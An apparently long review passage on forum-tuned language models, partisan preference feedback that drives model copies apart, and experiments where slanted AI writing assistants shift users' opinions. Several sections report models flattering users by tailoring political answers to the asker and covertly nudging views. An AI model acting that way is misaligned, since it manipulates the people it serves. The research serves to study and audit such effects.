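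The advice suits a tool meant to calm people down. A forum that wants its tool to sound like a member might choose a fine-tuned version instead, because the raters found those versions' replies more human, though worse as counterspeech. The fine-tuned versions' replies averaged about 17 tokens (words or parts of words), against 73 for the untuned versions, and few contained the appeals to good behaviour typical of the untuned replies.

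### Caricature without training

Context supplied at the time of use can also produce a caricature when a model is asked to impersonate someone. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) had six models from the Gemini, Mistral and DeepSeek families imitate 1,186 real users of X during the 2024 US presidential election. Each model replied to the same tweets as the person it was imitating, which allows an unusually direct comparison with human replies. The models were given only the user's political leaning in one condition, and the user's nickname, profile and a sample of past tweets in the other.

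The extra information made the imitations more consistent and also more extreme. When DeepSeek imitated Republicans, the share of its replies on the Republican side rose from about 45% to 95%. When it imitated politically neutral users, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%, so it portrayed most of them as partisans. Toxicity also rose, sometimes above the level of the real users. The models caricatured users on both sides, but right-leaning users more.

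Churina and Jaidka found the opposite with GPT-3.5, which stayed much milder than people when given example posts in the input. The difference probably comes from the models and the tasks they were given. A model can keep an assistant's usual politeness while arguing a point in a given style, but not while playing a particular partisan in an election campaign.

Simulations of whole forums also tend to stereotype. In *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (2025), disagreeable users wrote more toxic posts in both the simulation and real data, but the correlation between agreeableness and toxicity was stronger in the simulation (−0.32, compared with −0.18). *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations* (2025), which recreated Reddit discussions of the 2016 US election, found that comments resembled each other more when the prompt told the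 model to support or oppose a candidate. A single line in the instructions for a forum's tool could cause this kind of exaggeration, without any training.

### What toxicity scores miss

Most of these comparisons depend on classifiers that are highly sensitive to particular words. Wald and Pfahler point out that their classifier rates "gay" as severely toxic, which may be why all their models, including the base model, scored worst on prompts about homosexual people. "Poor" counts as negative and "rich" as positive, so a model can appear biased just by repeating the question.

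Polite contempt can get a low toxicity score. GPT-Neo produced text suggesting that asexual people might have a physical or mental flaw that kept them from earning money, and the classifier gave it only 0.25. The sentiment scores failed too. One reply from the WallStreetBets variant insulted women's intelligence but scored 0.65, which is clearly positive.

Asking a model to be polite can make the problem worse. When Churina and Jaidka told GPT-3.5 to be polite, toxicity fell, but sarcasm and hostility remained. One of its arguments included an invitation to everyone to "start a conversation and share ideas" and ended with hashtags calling a politician a crook.

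In some communities the most harmful posts aren't rude. Among the six that Chu and colleagues studied, the one opposed to eating disorders had the highest toxicity, apparently higher than the one that glorified them. Its members were angry about diet culture. A gentle post encouraging someone to skip meals would be much more dangerous, and a model that copied such posts perfectly could still pass a toxicity test.

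Average toxicity scores can also hide differences between opening posts and comments. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) compared a simulated technology forum with the real one on Voat, a site similar to Reddit. The simulation was somewhat more toxic overall, scoring 0.143 against 0.119. But its opening posts were nearly four times as toxic as the real ones, while its comments were less toxic.

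Scores from different studies are not directly comparable. The 8.8% for Gemma came from a classifier that detects abuse of groups, while the 13.3% for the Reddit-tuned Llama came from Perspective, which detects language likely to make people leave a discussion. Neither measures how politically extreme an opinion is, so a tuned model could become more extreme without its toxicity score rising.

### Small models and large ones

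The tuned models in these studies are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and their faults may not carry over to current ones. The GPT-2 in CommunityLM had 124 million weights and was trained on the same tweets ten times, which helps explain why it repeated so many of them. A larger model needs less tuning because its original training already covered a good deal of how different groups talk. Jiang and colleagues found that an untuned GPT-3 matched the real tweets' score of 93.33% when the prompt merely began "As a Democrat" or "As a Republican". A forum that starts with a strong model could reach the tone it wants with lighter training, and so with less risk of damaging the model's other abilities.

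Newer models may also be milder before tuning. Churina and Jaidka used GPT-3.5 partly because larger, newer models often refuse to engage with adversarial content. Tuning on a forum might weaken this tendency to refuse, since tuning on even harmless data easily weakened it in smaller models.

But a larger model doesn't necessarily imitate a community more accurately, because it has also learned more stereotypes. A small model caricatures a forum when it is trained on too much of the forum's text and too little else. A large one may do so because its training data includes many descriptions of what Republicans or cyclists are supposed to be like, much of it written by their opponents. Nudo and colleagues found that the larger versions of their models tended to exaggerate more, and the larger Gemini wrote mostly partisan replies even when given only a user's leaning.

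Separating these causes would require training models of several sizes on the same forum, for the same number of passes, and comparing each with the members' own posts. Much of the software and methodology for this already exists. *RedditPersona* (2026) provides software that turns Reddit posts into adapters for current model families, including Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma, though it trains one adapter for many communities and names the relevant community in the model's instructions. *Handle with CARE* (2026) has a suitable scoring method. It gives a model a news article and, in some conditions, the name of one of 207 subreddits, then compares the model's comment with what that subreddit's members wrote about the same article.

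## Partisan feedback that drives copies of one model apart

A forum that tunes a model by votes gives it only judgements about which outputs are better, not new text to imitate. Törnberg and colleagues tested whether such judgements can make two identical copies of a model diverge. Both copies trained on the same questions and candidate answers, and only the judges' politics differed. The researchers were concerned more with competing chatbots than with forums. If Republicans and Democrats favour different chatbots, and each chatbot learns from its own users, the chatbots may diverge, which would give people more reason to choose a chatbot by its politics. They call this the "centrifugal alignment spiral".

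### Two synthetic audiences

The training experiment used simulated audiences instead of human judges. The researchers built these audiences from OpinionQA, a dataset of multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys that shows how Democrats and Republicans answered each one. They used the 500 questions, out of 1,078, on which the parties differed most for training, and 160 questions with large partisan gaps from a separate set of 231 for testing.

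The base model wrote eight answers to each training question, and each answer had to pick one of the listed options. A synthetic user then ranked the answers by how many people in the user's party had picked the same option in the survey. The top and bottom answers formed a preference pair, with ties broken at random.

In an invented example, 80% of Democrats want stricter gun laws, 15% want no change and 5% want looser laws, while the figures for Republicans are 30%, 50% and 20%. If the eight answers include all three options, every synthetic Democrat prefers "stricter" to "looser", and every synthetic Republican prefers "no change" to "looser". Fifty users judged each question. One copy's audience was 90% Democratic and 10% Republican, or about 45 Democrats and five Republicans, and the other copy's was the reverse.

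These audiences are more uniform than any real party. In the example, 30% of real Republicans want stricter gun laws, but no synthetic Republican votes that way. Feedback can also only select among answers that the base model already gives. If all eight answers pick the same option, the question produces no pairs to train the copies on.

### What the training does to the weights

For each pair, direct preference optimisation computes a margin, which measures how much training has favoured the preferred answer over the rejected one since the frozen original:

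margin = log(new probability of preferred ÷ old probability) − log(new probability of rejected ÷ old probability)

The weights then change to reduce the loss, −log σ(β × margin), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) and the researchers fixed β at 0.1. A pair with a large positive margin no longer affects the weights much, while a pair that the model still gets the wrong way round affects them strongly. In the main experiment, the researchers trained low-rank adapters for all three models.

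When users disagree, their pairs train the model in opposite directions. Suppose 90% of the pairs for a question rank answer A above answer B and 10% rank B above A. Training until the loss stopped falling would bring σ(0.1 × margin) to 0.9 and multiply the odds of A over B by 9^10, or about 3.5 billion. Even a 60/40 split would multiply the odds by about 58. With enough training, a modest majority can therefore remove a minority's preferred answer almost completely.

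The experiment stopped far short of that point, and the amount of training made a large difference. With one pass through the data and a low learning rate, paired copies of one model gave different answers to 3.1% of the test questions, and paired copies of another differed on 3.8%. The main results come from two passes at three times that learning rate.

### How far the copies moved apart

Choice divergence is the share of test questions on which the two copies pick different options. The directional political gap measures whether the differences follow party lines. Each option's margin is its support among Democrats minus its support among Republicans. In the gun example, that is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 for "stricter" and 0.15 − 0.50 = −0.35 for "no change". If the Democratic copy picks "stricter" and the Republican copy picks "no change", the question contributes 0.50 − (−0.35) = 0.85. If they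 pick the same option, it contributes 0. The gap is the average contribution over all the questions.

The researchers repeated the procedure five times for each of three models. The copies of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B gave different answers to an average of 40.9% of the test questions, or about 65 of the 160. The average was 20.6% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1% for Mistral-7B. The directional gap had the expected sign in all 15 runs.

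The consistent direction of the copies' differences is better evidence than the percentages, because two copies can disagree through chance in training. The main experiment had no pair of copies trained on the same audience for comparison. A single model can also often give inconsistent answers. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that Arya, a chatbot from the conservative social network Gab, gave varying answers to 42.5% of 80 questions when researchers asked each one three times. Törnberg and colleagues turned off random sampling during their tests, which removes that kind of inconsistency but not the chance effects of training. With a differently worded prompt, GPT-OSS's copies still diverged, but less clearly along party lines.

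### Subjects left out of training

A copy might have learned only a few positions on subjects that came up in both training and testing. To check this, the researchers removed a subject from training and tested the copies on that subject alone. They did this for four subjects: foreign policy; government and media; economic policy and welfare; and culture, identity and immigration.

Qwen's copies still gave different answers to 39.8% of the questions, or 33.7% with the alternative prompt. They kept about two-thirds of the directional gap with one prompt and over four-fifths with the other. So Qwen seems to have learned which opinions go together, and feedback about welfare could change its answers about immigration. Mistral showed a stable effect of this kind mainly on economic policy and welfare. GPT-OSS's copies often gave different answers, but the direction of the difference varied with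 the subject and the prompt.

Some of these tests were small. Foreign policy had only eight usable questions, yet it counted as much towards Qwen's average as culture, identity and immigration, which had almost 50. The finding still matters to the two road forums, because drivers who vote only on posts about parking might also change how their tool writes about taxes, without anyone noticing until the subject came up.

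### More feedback, and pooled feedback

The researchers used a smaller Qwen model, with half a billion weights, to vary the amount and source of feedback. When the number of synthetic users per question rose from 10 to 20 to 50, choice divergence rose from 20.6% to 26.9% to 32.9%, although the questions were the same and the users were no more extreme. Since synthetic members of one party always agree, adding users mostly repeats the same pairs, which is much like training for longer.

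In the second test, the researchers replaced part of each copy's feedback with feedback from the whole survey population. The middle column below is based on the assumption that this population splits evenly between the parties.

| Share of feedback pooled | Approximate party split in each copy's feedback | Choice divergence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90/10 | 31.9% |
| 25% | 80/20 | 21.3% |
| 50% | 70/30 | 16.9% |
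| 75% | 60/40 | 10.0% |
| All | 50/50 | 3.8% |

Pooling therefore works well, at least in this model. In the last row, both copies had the same target but separate random draws of users, so the gap between them is a rough estimate of how far copies diverge by chance. By that estimate, about four points of the divergence in the other rows may be noise.

Each test ran each condition only once, but both included 20 users per question with no pooling. Those two runs had identical settings apart from the random seed, yet one gave 26.9% and the other 31.9%. The six-point rise between 20 and 50 users is barely larger than this five-point difference, but the 28-point fall under pooling is much larger.

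### Do people sort themselves by model?

This effect matters only if models' real audiences lean to one side politically. The main evidence on this is a companion experiment with 1,884 American participants, led by co-author Michael Heseltine. Participants evaluated outputs from four AI systems and then chose one to use, with pay for accurate answers. Some saw brand names and others saw neutral labels, and some began with political questions and others with general knowledge.

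Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and Democrats were more likely to choose Anthropic's Claude. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 in the later one, even though the later task paid participants for accuracy. 71% of participants returned to a model they had preferred before, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Törnberg and colleagues' estimates imply a rate of about 65% without brand names and 77% with them, so brands strengthened loyalty but did not create most of it.

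If equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans chose between two models, even the larger gap, 19.9 points, would give each model an audience about 60% from one party, far from a 90/10 split. In the pooling test, feedback split roughly 60/40 produced a divergence of 10.0%, above chance but less than a third of the main figure for that model.

The actual market looks even less sorted. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), a survey from February, 49% of Republicans and Republican leaners said they used chatbots, as did 50% on the Democratic side. According to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), 44% of adults used ChatGPT, 8% Grok and 6% Claude. About nine in ten chatbot users therefore use ChatGPT, so its audience can't lean very strongly toward either party. The shares for the seven brands add up to 116% of adults,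 which means the average user uses more than two. Strong sorting is more plausible for Grok and Claude, which have far fewer users.

Nobody has yet shown that people choose between models based on the differences that partisan feedback produces. Participants in the companion experiment chose among existing products, not between the Democratic and Republican copies. Törnberg and colleagues suggest testing this directly with a blinded choice between those two copies. People would probably notice large differences. In the experiments in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (2026), most people correctly perceived whether a chatbot leaned left or right, but those chatbots had been set up to lean.

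People may also choose a model by its reputation. *AI's Political Architecture* reports that Americans judged Grok's answers more left-wing than those of any other major model released by late summer 2025. On that evidence, Grok would have been a poor choice for a Republican who wanted conservative answers.

Grok's political leaning has since shifted. 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, reports an October 2026 test in which the research group Convovo told models to recommend a candidate in each of 479 American election races, three times per race. When the answers named a major-party candidate, GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat about 97% of the time and Grok 4.7 picked the Republican about 92% of the time. But the result depended on the set-up. With web search off and the candidates listed, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the races.

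Companies can create differences this large without any feedback from users, so the differences are not evidence for the spiral. Brookings reports that Musk called one of Grok's answers "idiotic" and promised to fix it, and a new version gave a different answer the next day. Gab made Arya conservative on purpose. Truth Social's chatbot cited mostly conservative outlets but still scored left of centre on two political quizzes, so giving a model partisan sources isn't always enough to make it share their politics.

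### When differences grow and when they fade

Törnberg and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of sorting and training with 5,000 users and four models. Each user has a fixed position between −1 (left) and 1 (right), and most are near −0.4 or 0.4. The models start close to the centre with small random differences.

Users tend to choose a model close to their own position. A number α sets how much the distance matters. With α = 4, a user is about two-thirds as likely to choose a model that is 0.1 further away. Each model then moves towards the average position in its users' feedback:

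new position = old position + η × (audience average − old position) − λ × old position

Here η is how strongly a model responds to feedback. The last term is regularisation, which pulls every model back towards a neutral baseline with strength λ. In the standard simulation, η is 0.05 and λ is 0.01, so a model at 0.10 whose users average 0.25 would move to 0.1065 in one round.

With α = 4, small initial differences grew, and models that began slightly to the left or right mostly kept their order (the correlation between first and last positions was 0.974). Shuffling the feedback among the models before each update largely stopped the growth, even though users chose exactly as before. Users sorting themselves among the models therefore isn't enough to drive the models apart, and each model also has to learn from its own audience.

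The equations also allow a rough calculation of where growth begins. Suppose one model is slightly to the right of the others. It attracts more right-leaning users, and their average moves right by about 0.41 × α times the model's lead, where 0.41 is the average user's distance from the centre. The lead grows if

0.41 × α > 1 + λ/η

which in the standard simulation means an α above about 2.9.

The companion experiment doesn't determine α, because the same choice gap could come from sensitive users and similar models or from less sensitive users and more distinct models. Törnberg and colleagues give four estimates of α: 1.03, 2.02, 2.07 and 4.03. Only the highest exceeds the threshold of 2.9, so by this calculation the differences would fade in three of the four cases. Increasing λ to 0.05 raises the threshold to about 4.9, above all four estimates. But if users also return to their previous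 model as often as the participants did, the threshold falls to about 1.8 at the original λ, and differences would grow in three of the four cases. The researchers note that some of this loyalty may simply reflect satisfaction with a good model. They also find plausible scenarios on both sides of the threshold.

The simulation leaves out much of what might keep models from diverging, such as users' concern for price and quality. Its users care only about political fit and, in some versions, habit. A round doesn't correspond to any period of time, so the results don't predict when real chatbots would diverge.

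### Why divergence here is not extremity

In the simulation, no model can become more extreme than its average user except through random noise. A model stops moving when the pull of its users balances the pull of the baseline, at η/(η + λ) times the audience average, or 83% of it in the standard simulation. Even a model that attracted all the right-leaning users and nobody else would have an audience average of about 0.4 and settle near 0.33. The models can still move far apart. The users never change their minds, so the simulation can't show polarisation among people.

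By contrast, training rewards each fine-tuned copy for giving its party's most popular answer. If 60% of Democrats chose the most popular Democratic answer on each of the 160 test questions, a copy that always gave that answer would agree with the average Democrat on only 96 of them. No single answer would be extreme, but the copy would follow the party line more consistently than almost any Democrat. This resembles the caricatures that models produce when told to play a partisan.

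Multiple-choice answers also have no tone, so a copy could become much ruder about Republicans without any change in its choice divergence. The experiment did not test for insults.

### One model that tailors its answers

A company could have one model answer Democrats and Republicans differently instead of training separate partisan models. Törnberg and colleagues tried this by training each model on balanced feedback and labelling every example with the user's party. Mistral then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to about 19–24% of new questions, while Qwen did so for only 3–4%. The order was reversed in the main experiment, where Qwen's separate copies diverged most and Mistral's least. Perhaps a model that learns to tailor its answers to the user shifts less as a whole, but with one training run per model this is only a suggestion.

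Deployed models already tailor their answers when they are told who is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) varied the description of the person asking, from a progressive Democrat through think-tank researchers to a conservative Republican. As the description moved right, every model gave fewer answers that matched Democrats better than Republicans, with at most small exceptions. Developers' choices also affect how models respond to a user's politics. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared scripted users who differed only in their stated politics. GPT accommodated users consistently, while Grok accommodated conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers. Claude refused most users, and though it answered conservatives more often, it did not adopt their views.

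The effect is much smaller when the model has to infer a person's politics from earlier conversations. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 people in five states asked their own ChatGPT accounts election questions just before the November midterms. Each person asked the same questions with the memory feature on and off. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party, or roughly a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. These results are preliminary. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about voting, and the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised.

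A slant in emphasis may still matter, because people mostly want information. *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* found that Americans who discuss politics with Claude get information rather than recommendations from it. Anyone can compare the outputs of two public variants, but someone reading a single answer can't see what another user's answer left out.

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) uses a theoretical model to argue that tilted advice does the most damage when a person's preferences and existing beliefs conflict, and the least when they agree. A loyal Democrat who doubts that a Democratic policy works would be at more risk than one who is already convinced. If so, studies of echo chambers that look only at committed partisans could miss the people tailored advice affects most.

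### Who decides the shared target

Pooling feedback requires someone who controls all the copies. A company with several variants could do it alone. Competing companies would have to cooperate, and Törnberg and colleagues suggest shared reference datasets, common evaluation standards and independent audits. They acknowledge that companies have reasons to guard their data and please their existing users. If two forums run their own copies on their own machines, nobody controls both. Their members also might not want pooling, since they tuned their copies to sound like themselves.

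Developers also have options that don't depend on rivals. They can regularise updates more strongly, or test before release how feedback from different audiences would change a model. Brookings recommends recruiting raters with more varied politics and backgrounds. Developers can also use less feedback. *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* recounts how OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its model sycophantic and said it would rely less on short-term feedback.

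Pooling also requires a political choice about whose preferences count. Suppose the drivers' forum casts four times as many votes as the cyclists'. If every vote counts equally, the shared model learns mainly from drivers. If each forum counts equally, a cyclist's vote has four times the weight of a driver's. Either way, members who vote often have more influence than those who rarely vote. Törnberg and colleagues think such decisions need public participation, independent oversight and ways to contest them.

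The title of *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) suggests one possible rule: a model could aim for answers that people on both sides approve of about equally, so that the larger group doesn't automatically win. Equal approval isn't sufficient, because an answer that everyone dislikes would also qualify. Someone also has to decide which groups count as sides. On road policy, for example, balancing the approval of drivers and cyclists would leave out people who take the bus.

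There is also a case for letting variants differ. Andrew Hall of the Stanford Graduate School of Business points out that letting people choose among models with different politics lowers the stakes, because no company then seems to dictate values to everyone, though it may also leave people hearing only what they already believe. How serious that is depends on whether a slanted model changes its users' opinions.

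## Experiments on people who write or judge with a slanted AI

A forum's votes can train its members as well as its model, and the effect on members doesn't depend on AI. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, collected 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. They trained a classifier to recognise moral outrage and tested whether likes and shares for outrage on one day predicted more outrage the next. They defined moral outrage as feelings such as anger or disgust at a perceived wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish.

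A user who got twice the usual feedback for outraged tweets posted only about 2–3% more of them the next day, after adjustment for things like the user's number of followers and the feedback on their other tweets. The effect was weaker in people who had been tweeting for longer, so it would be wrong to compound 2% a day over a year.

Brady and colleagues also tested whether the feedback was the cause, in two experiments with 120 people each. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from a supposed new network, then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, with an incentive to collect likes. In their first choice, participants favoured outrage by about five to one if most of the 12 tweets had been outraged, and the neutral tweet by about 1.7 to one if all 12 had been neutral. Both groups chose outrage more often over time when it earned more likes. Participants in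 the neutral network also learned to post neutral tweets when those earned more likes.

So people learn to post what a network rewards, whether that is anger or calm. The experiments don't show how much people care about likes when nobody has told them to collect any, and Brady and colleagues measured only what people posted, not whether they felt outraged. This matters for the two road forums because a forum may grow angrier after adopting a writing tool for reasons unrelated to the tool, so isolating the tool's effect requires a comparison group that writes without it.

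### Assistants that argue for one side

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known experiment of this kind. In it, 1,506 American participants saw an imitation Reddit discussion and were asked to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested a continuation whenever they paused, which they could accept word by word with the tab key. For half of these writers, the suggestions supported the view that social media is good, and for the other half, the view that it is bad.

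Jakesch and colleagues created the slant with hidden instructions. One instruction at the start wasn't enough, because the model's suggestions began to support the other side when a writer argued firmly for it. So they inserted a reminder just before the writer's latest sentence. With the reminder, raters judged that 86% of the full sentences the model suggested supported the intended side. The researchers had also tried fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned models didn't consistently produce the intended opinion.

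Writers whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that it is good, and those whose assistant was critical of it were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Each group's average opinion differed from the control group's by about half a standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary.

Laziness explains part of this, since people who finished in under 160 seconds shifted most, but those who spent four to six minutes still shifted by about a third of a standard deviation. Most writers also didn't leave the writing to the assistant. On average, they wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant.

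The assistants changed participants' opinions less than they changed their text. In a survey after the writing task, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Opinions shifted by about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction. An upward shift of that size would put the average person at about the 58th percentile of the control group. Because the two assistants pushed opinion in opposite directions, their slant must have caused the shifts, not merely the experience of writing with help.

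The task took about six minutes on average, and the researchers didn't follow up with participants. They didn't ask for opinions beforehand, in case participants then felt bound to stick to them. They asked afterwards what participants had thought before, but the assistant had affected those answers too. This makes any comparison between writers who already agreed with the assistant and writers who didn't less reliable, but it doesn't undermine the main comparison, which relies on random assignment.

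Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University later led two experiments with a similar design, described by Dolan (2026) in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In one, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in education. Some wrote unaided, some used an assistant that favoured the tests, and some read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without its help. The assistant moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale compared with the unaided group. It had a stronger effect than the list, so new arguments can't be the whole explanation.

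The other experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote, which fixes the main gap in the earlier design. Each participant wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant's slant was liberal on some subjects and conservative on others. The opinions of people who wrote with the slanted assistant moved towards its side, while the control group's did not change.

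According to Dolan, the shift in the testing experiment appeared even among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggestions. Williams-Ceci suggests that mere exposure may be enough. This finding needs some caution because the researchers randomly assigned who got the assistant, but participants chose whether to use its words, and those who refused every suggestion may differ from the rest in other ways.

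It is also unclear how the shift happens. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have just written, they may infer their opinions from it, or one side's arguments may come to mind more easily afterwards. Jakesch and colleagues found that the slant was already visible in participants' opening sentences and didn't increase as they wrote, which suggests that participants weren't gradually persuaded. Four of those researchers also worked on the later experiments, so replication by an unconnected group would be valuable.

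### Awareness and warnings

Few writers noticed the slant. In the social media experiment, 10% of those who agreed with the assistant and 30% of those who disagreed with it said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable. In Williams-Ceci's experiments, about three-quarters of the people who had an assistant called it "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

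In the experiment on four political subjects, Williams-Ceci's team told some participants that the assistant was biased before they wrote, and told others immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift, although the team had expected a warning to help.

Warnings worked better in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), in which 175 students diagnosed an invented disease from the colours of cells in 60 tissue samples. A simulated AI gave them advice, which was wrong for every sample with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. Students told nothing about the AI's accuracy misdiagnosed 29% of those samples. Those told it was right 80% of the time misdiagnosed 20%, and those told it was wrong 20% of the time misdiagnosed 13%.

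The students then classified 25 more samples without the AI. Those given no information about its errors still misjudged 19% of the samples with the 40/60 mix, while those told about the errors misjudged 7%, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. The warning also made no clear difference to how students classified new samples split exactly 50/50. The uninformed students had followed the AI even though they estimated its error rate quite accurately. In a later experiment, people given both the AI and a more general warning still made more mistakes than people who worked alone.

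DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested 2,144 Americans who each held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT tried to change their minds over three rounds of conversation. Among people given no warning about the model, agreement with the belief fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Others first read that the model's training data favoured the opposing party and saw a picture of its maker's chief executive with one of that party's politicians. Their agreement fell by 0.86 points, 28% less. Every participant talked to ChatGPT, so some of the 1.20-point fall might have happened without it, but this does not undermine the comparison between the two groups.

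The warned participants wrote more and argued more, which may help explain why warnings failed with the writing assistants. People can argue with a chatbot, and they can check a tissue sample by looking at it. A writer is unlikely to argue with or check a phrase suggested mid-sentence, because they are thinking about the essay and not the tool. Williams-Ceci proposes trying warnings that appear alongside the suggestions.

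The political warning would do little on a forum with its own tool, because it relied on telling people that the model favoured their opponents, and the drivers' tool favours drivers. Members who agree with a tool are less likely to notice its slant. In the social media experiment, writers who agreed with the model also accepted more of its suggestions.

### How a small bias can grow

When researchers build a slant into a writing assistant, their experiment can't show where a slant comes from. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) started with people's own errors instead. They showed 50 participants groups of 12 faces, each for half a second, and asked whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the groups were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

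The researchers then trained an image-recognition model on these 5,000 answers. On new faces, it answered "more sad" 65% of the time. To find out why the bias had grown, they trained the model on other sets of answers. In this table, bias means the percentage of "more sad" answers above 50%.

| Answers used for training | Accuracy of the answers | Bias in the answers | Bias of the trained model |
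|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Correct answers with 3% switched to "more sad" | 97% | 3 | 3 |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 | 15 |
| Random answers, slightly tilted towards "more sad" | 50% | 3 | 50 |

The same small bias grew a great deal when the answers were inconsistent and not at all when they were nearly all correct. The random case shows why. If 53% of the answers are "more sad" and the faces offer no clue about which, a model that also answers "more sad" 53% of the time will match

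0.53² + 0.47² = 50.2%

of the answers. A model that always answers "more sad" will match 53%. Training for accuracy therefore favours the more biased model. Real judgements fall between the extremes, and the model leans on the majority answer whenever the faces are hard to read.

This applies only partly to language models. If the software picks each word at random according to the model's probabilities, a 53% tendency can stay near 53%, but if it always picks the most likely word, the model can follow that tendency every time. Enough preference training can have the same effect, as in the earlier calculation for divided partisan feedback.

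The next stage tested whether people would adopt the exaggerated bias. Another 50 participants judged 300 groups of faces, saw the model's answer each time and could then change their own. Before working with the model, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. With the model, 56.3% of their initial answers were "more sad", and the figure reached 61.4% in the last of six blocks. They gave these initial answers before seeing the model's answer to the same faces, so they were learning the bias and not just copying individual answers.

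When people took the model's place, those who studied other people's answers went on to answer "more sad" 54.8% of the time, not significantly more than the original group. Participants who then worked with their answers also showed no significant increase in bias. These participants changed their minds in 11% of disagreements, compared with 33% for participants who disagreed with the model.

Glickman and Sharot swapped the labels to test whether people were persuaded by the model's answers or by the belief that a machine had given them, and found that both mattered. When participants believed that the model's answers came from a person, their "more sad" answers still rose, but only from 50.5% to 55.3%. When they believed that a person's answers came from an AI, the rise was from 49.0% to 54.6%. The first condition most closely resembles a forum where members publish a tool's drafts under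 their own names. Readers there might pick up the tool's slant, though more slowly than if they knew its source.

Two other experiments tested different kinds of judgement. In one, 120 people estimated what share of moving dots were travelling to the right, and a simple program overstated the share by about 25 percentage points. Participants' own estimates went from 0.6 points too high to 2.7 points too high, a shift equal to about 8% of the program's bias. An accurate program reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants thought the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, but the two influenced them equally.

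The other experiment, with 100 people, used pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion, which showed a white man 85% of the time when asked for a financial manager. After seeing these pictures, participants picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager in 38% of choices, up from 32%. People who had looked at abstract patterns instead showed no such rise.

Glickman and Sharot describe a feedback loop, but they tested only one round of it. They didn't train a new model on the judgements of the people who had become more biased, so the snowball effect they describe is an inference. They also didn't test how long the bias lasts. People can get better with practice on a task with a right answer, but a forum arguing about speed limits gets no such correction. In the original group, the bias fell from 6.7 points in the first quarter of the task to 1.9 in the rest.

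### AI help that improves discussion

Other experiments have found that AI improves online discussion. For *Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online*, Shahid, Dittgen and colleagues (2024) recruited 600 people in India and the United States, most of whom only rated or checked comments. In the writing task, 103 participants had to write constructive replies to Reddit threads containing homophobic or Islamophobic posts. Half wrote alone. The rest wrote a draft, had GPT-4 rewrite it, and could then accept, edit or reject the new version.

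Raters compared pairs of comments and judged the AI-assisted one more constructive 64% of the time. The paper describes this as "3.19 times more likely", but 64% to 36% is less than two to one. Among writers who used the AI's version, the average toxicity score fell from 0.18 in the draft to 0.08 in the final comment. Writing took 5.2 minutes on average with the AI and 6.7 without it. Comments written with AI help were about as similar to each other in meaning as those written without it, and their vocabulary was more varied.

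The AI's rewrites sometimes changed the opinions people had expressed. One Indian participant wanted to protect gay people's rights but opposed same-sex marriage, which the AI's version supported. Others complained that the suggestions were too moderate or sounded like a human resources department. When people edited the AI's text, they made it less positive and slightly more toxic. The few who wrote their own instructions didn't all want politeness, and one asked the AI to make the other side "sound dumb for being so bigoted".

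*AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on simulated social media. AI summaries of the discussion improved the quality of users' comments without systematically making them more toxic, but people engaged less with the threads and their comments became more similar to the summaries. *Narratives and Perspectives* (Govers, Sew and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 144 people, found that users' opinions were affected by summaries showing what percentage of commenters agreed or disagreed.

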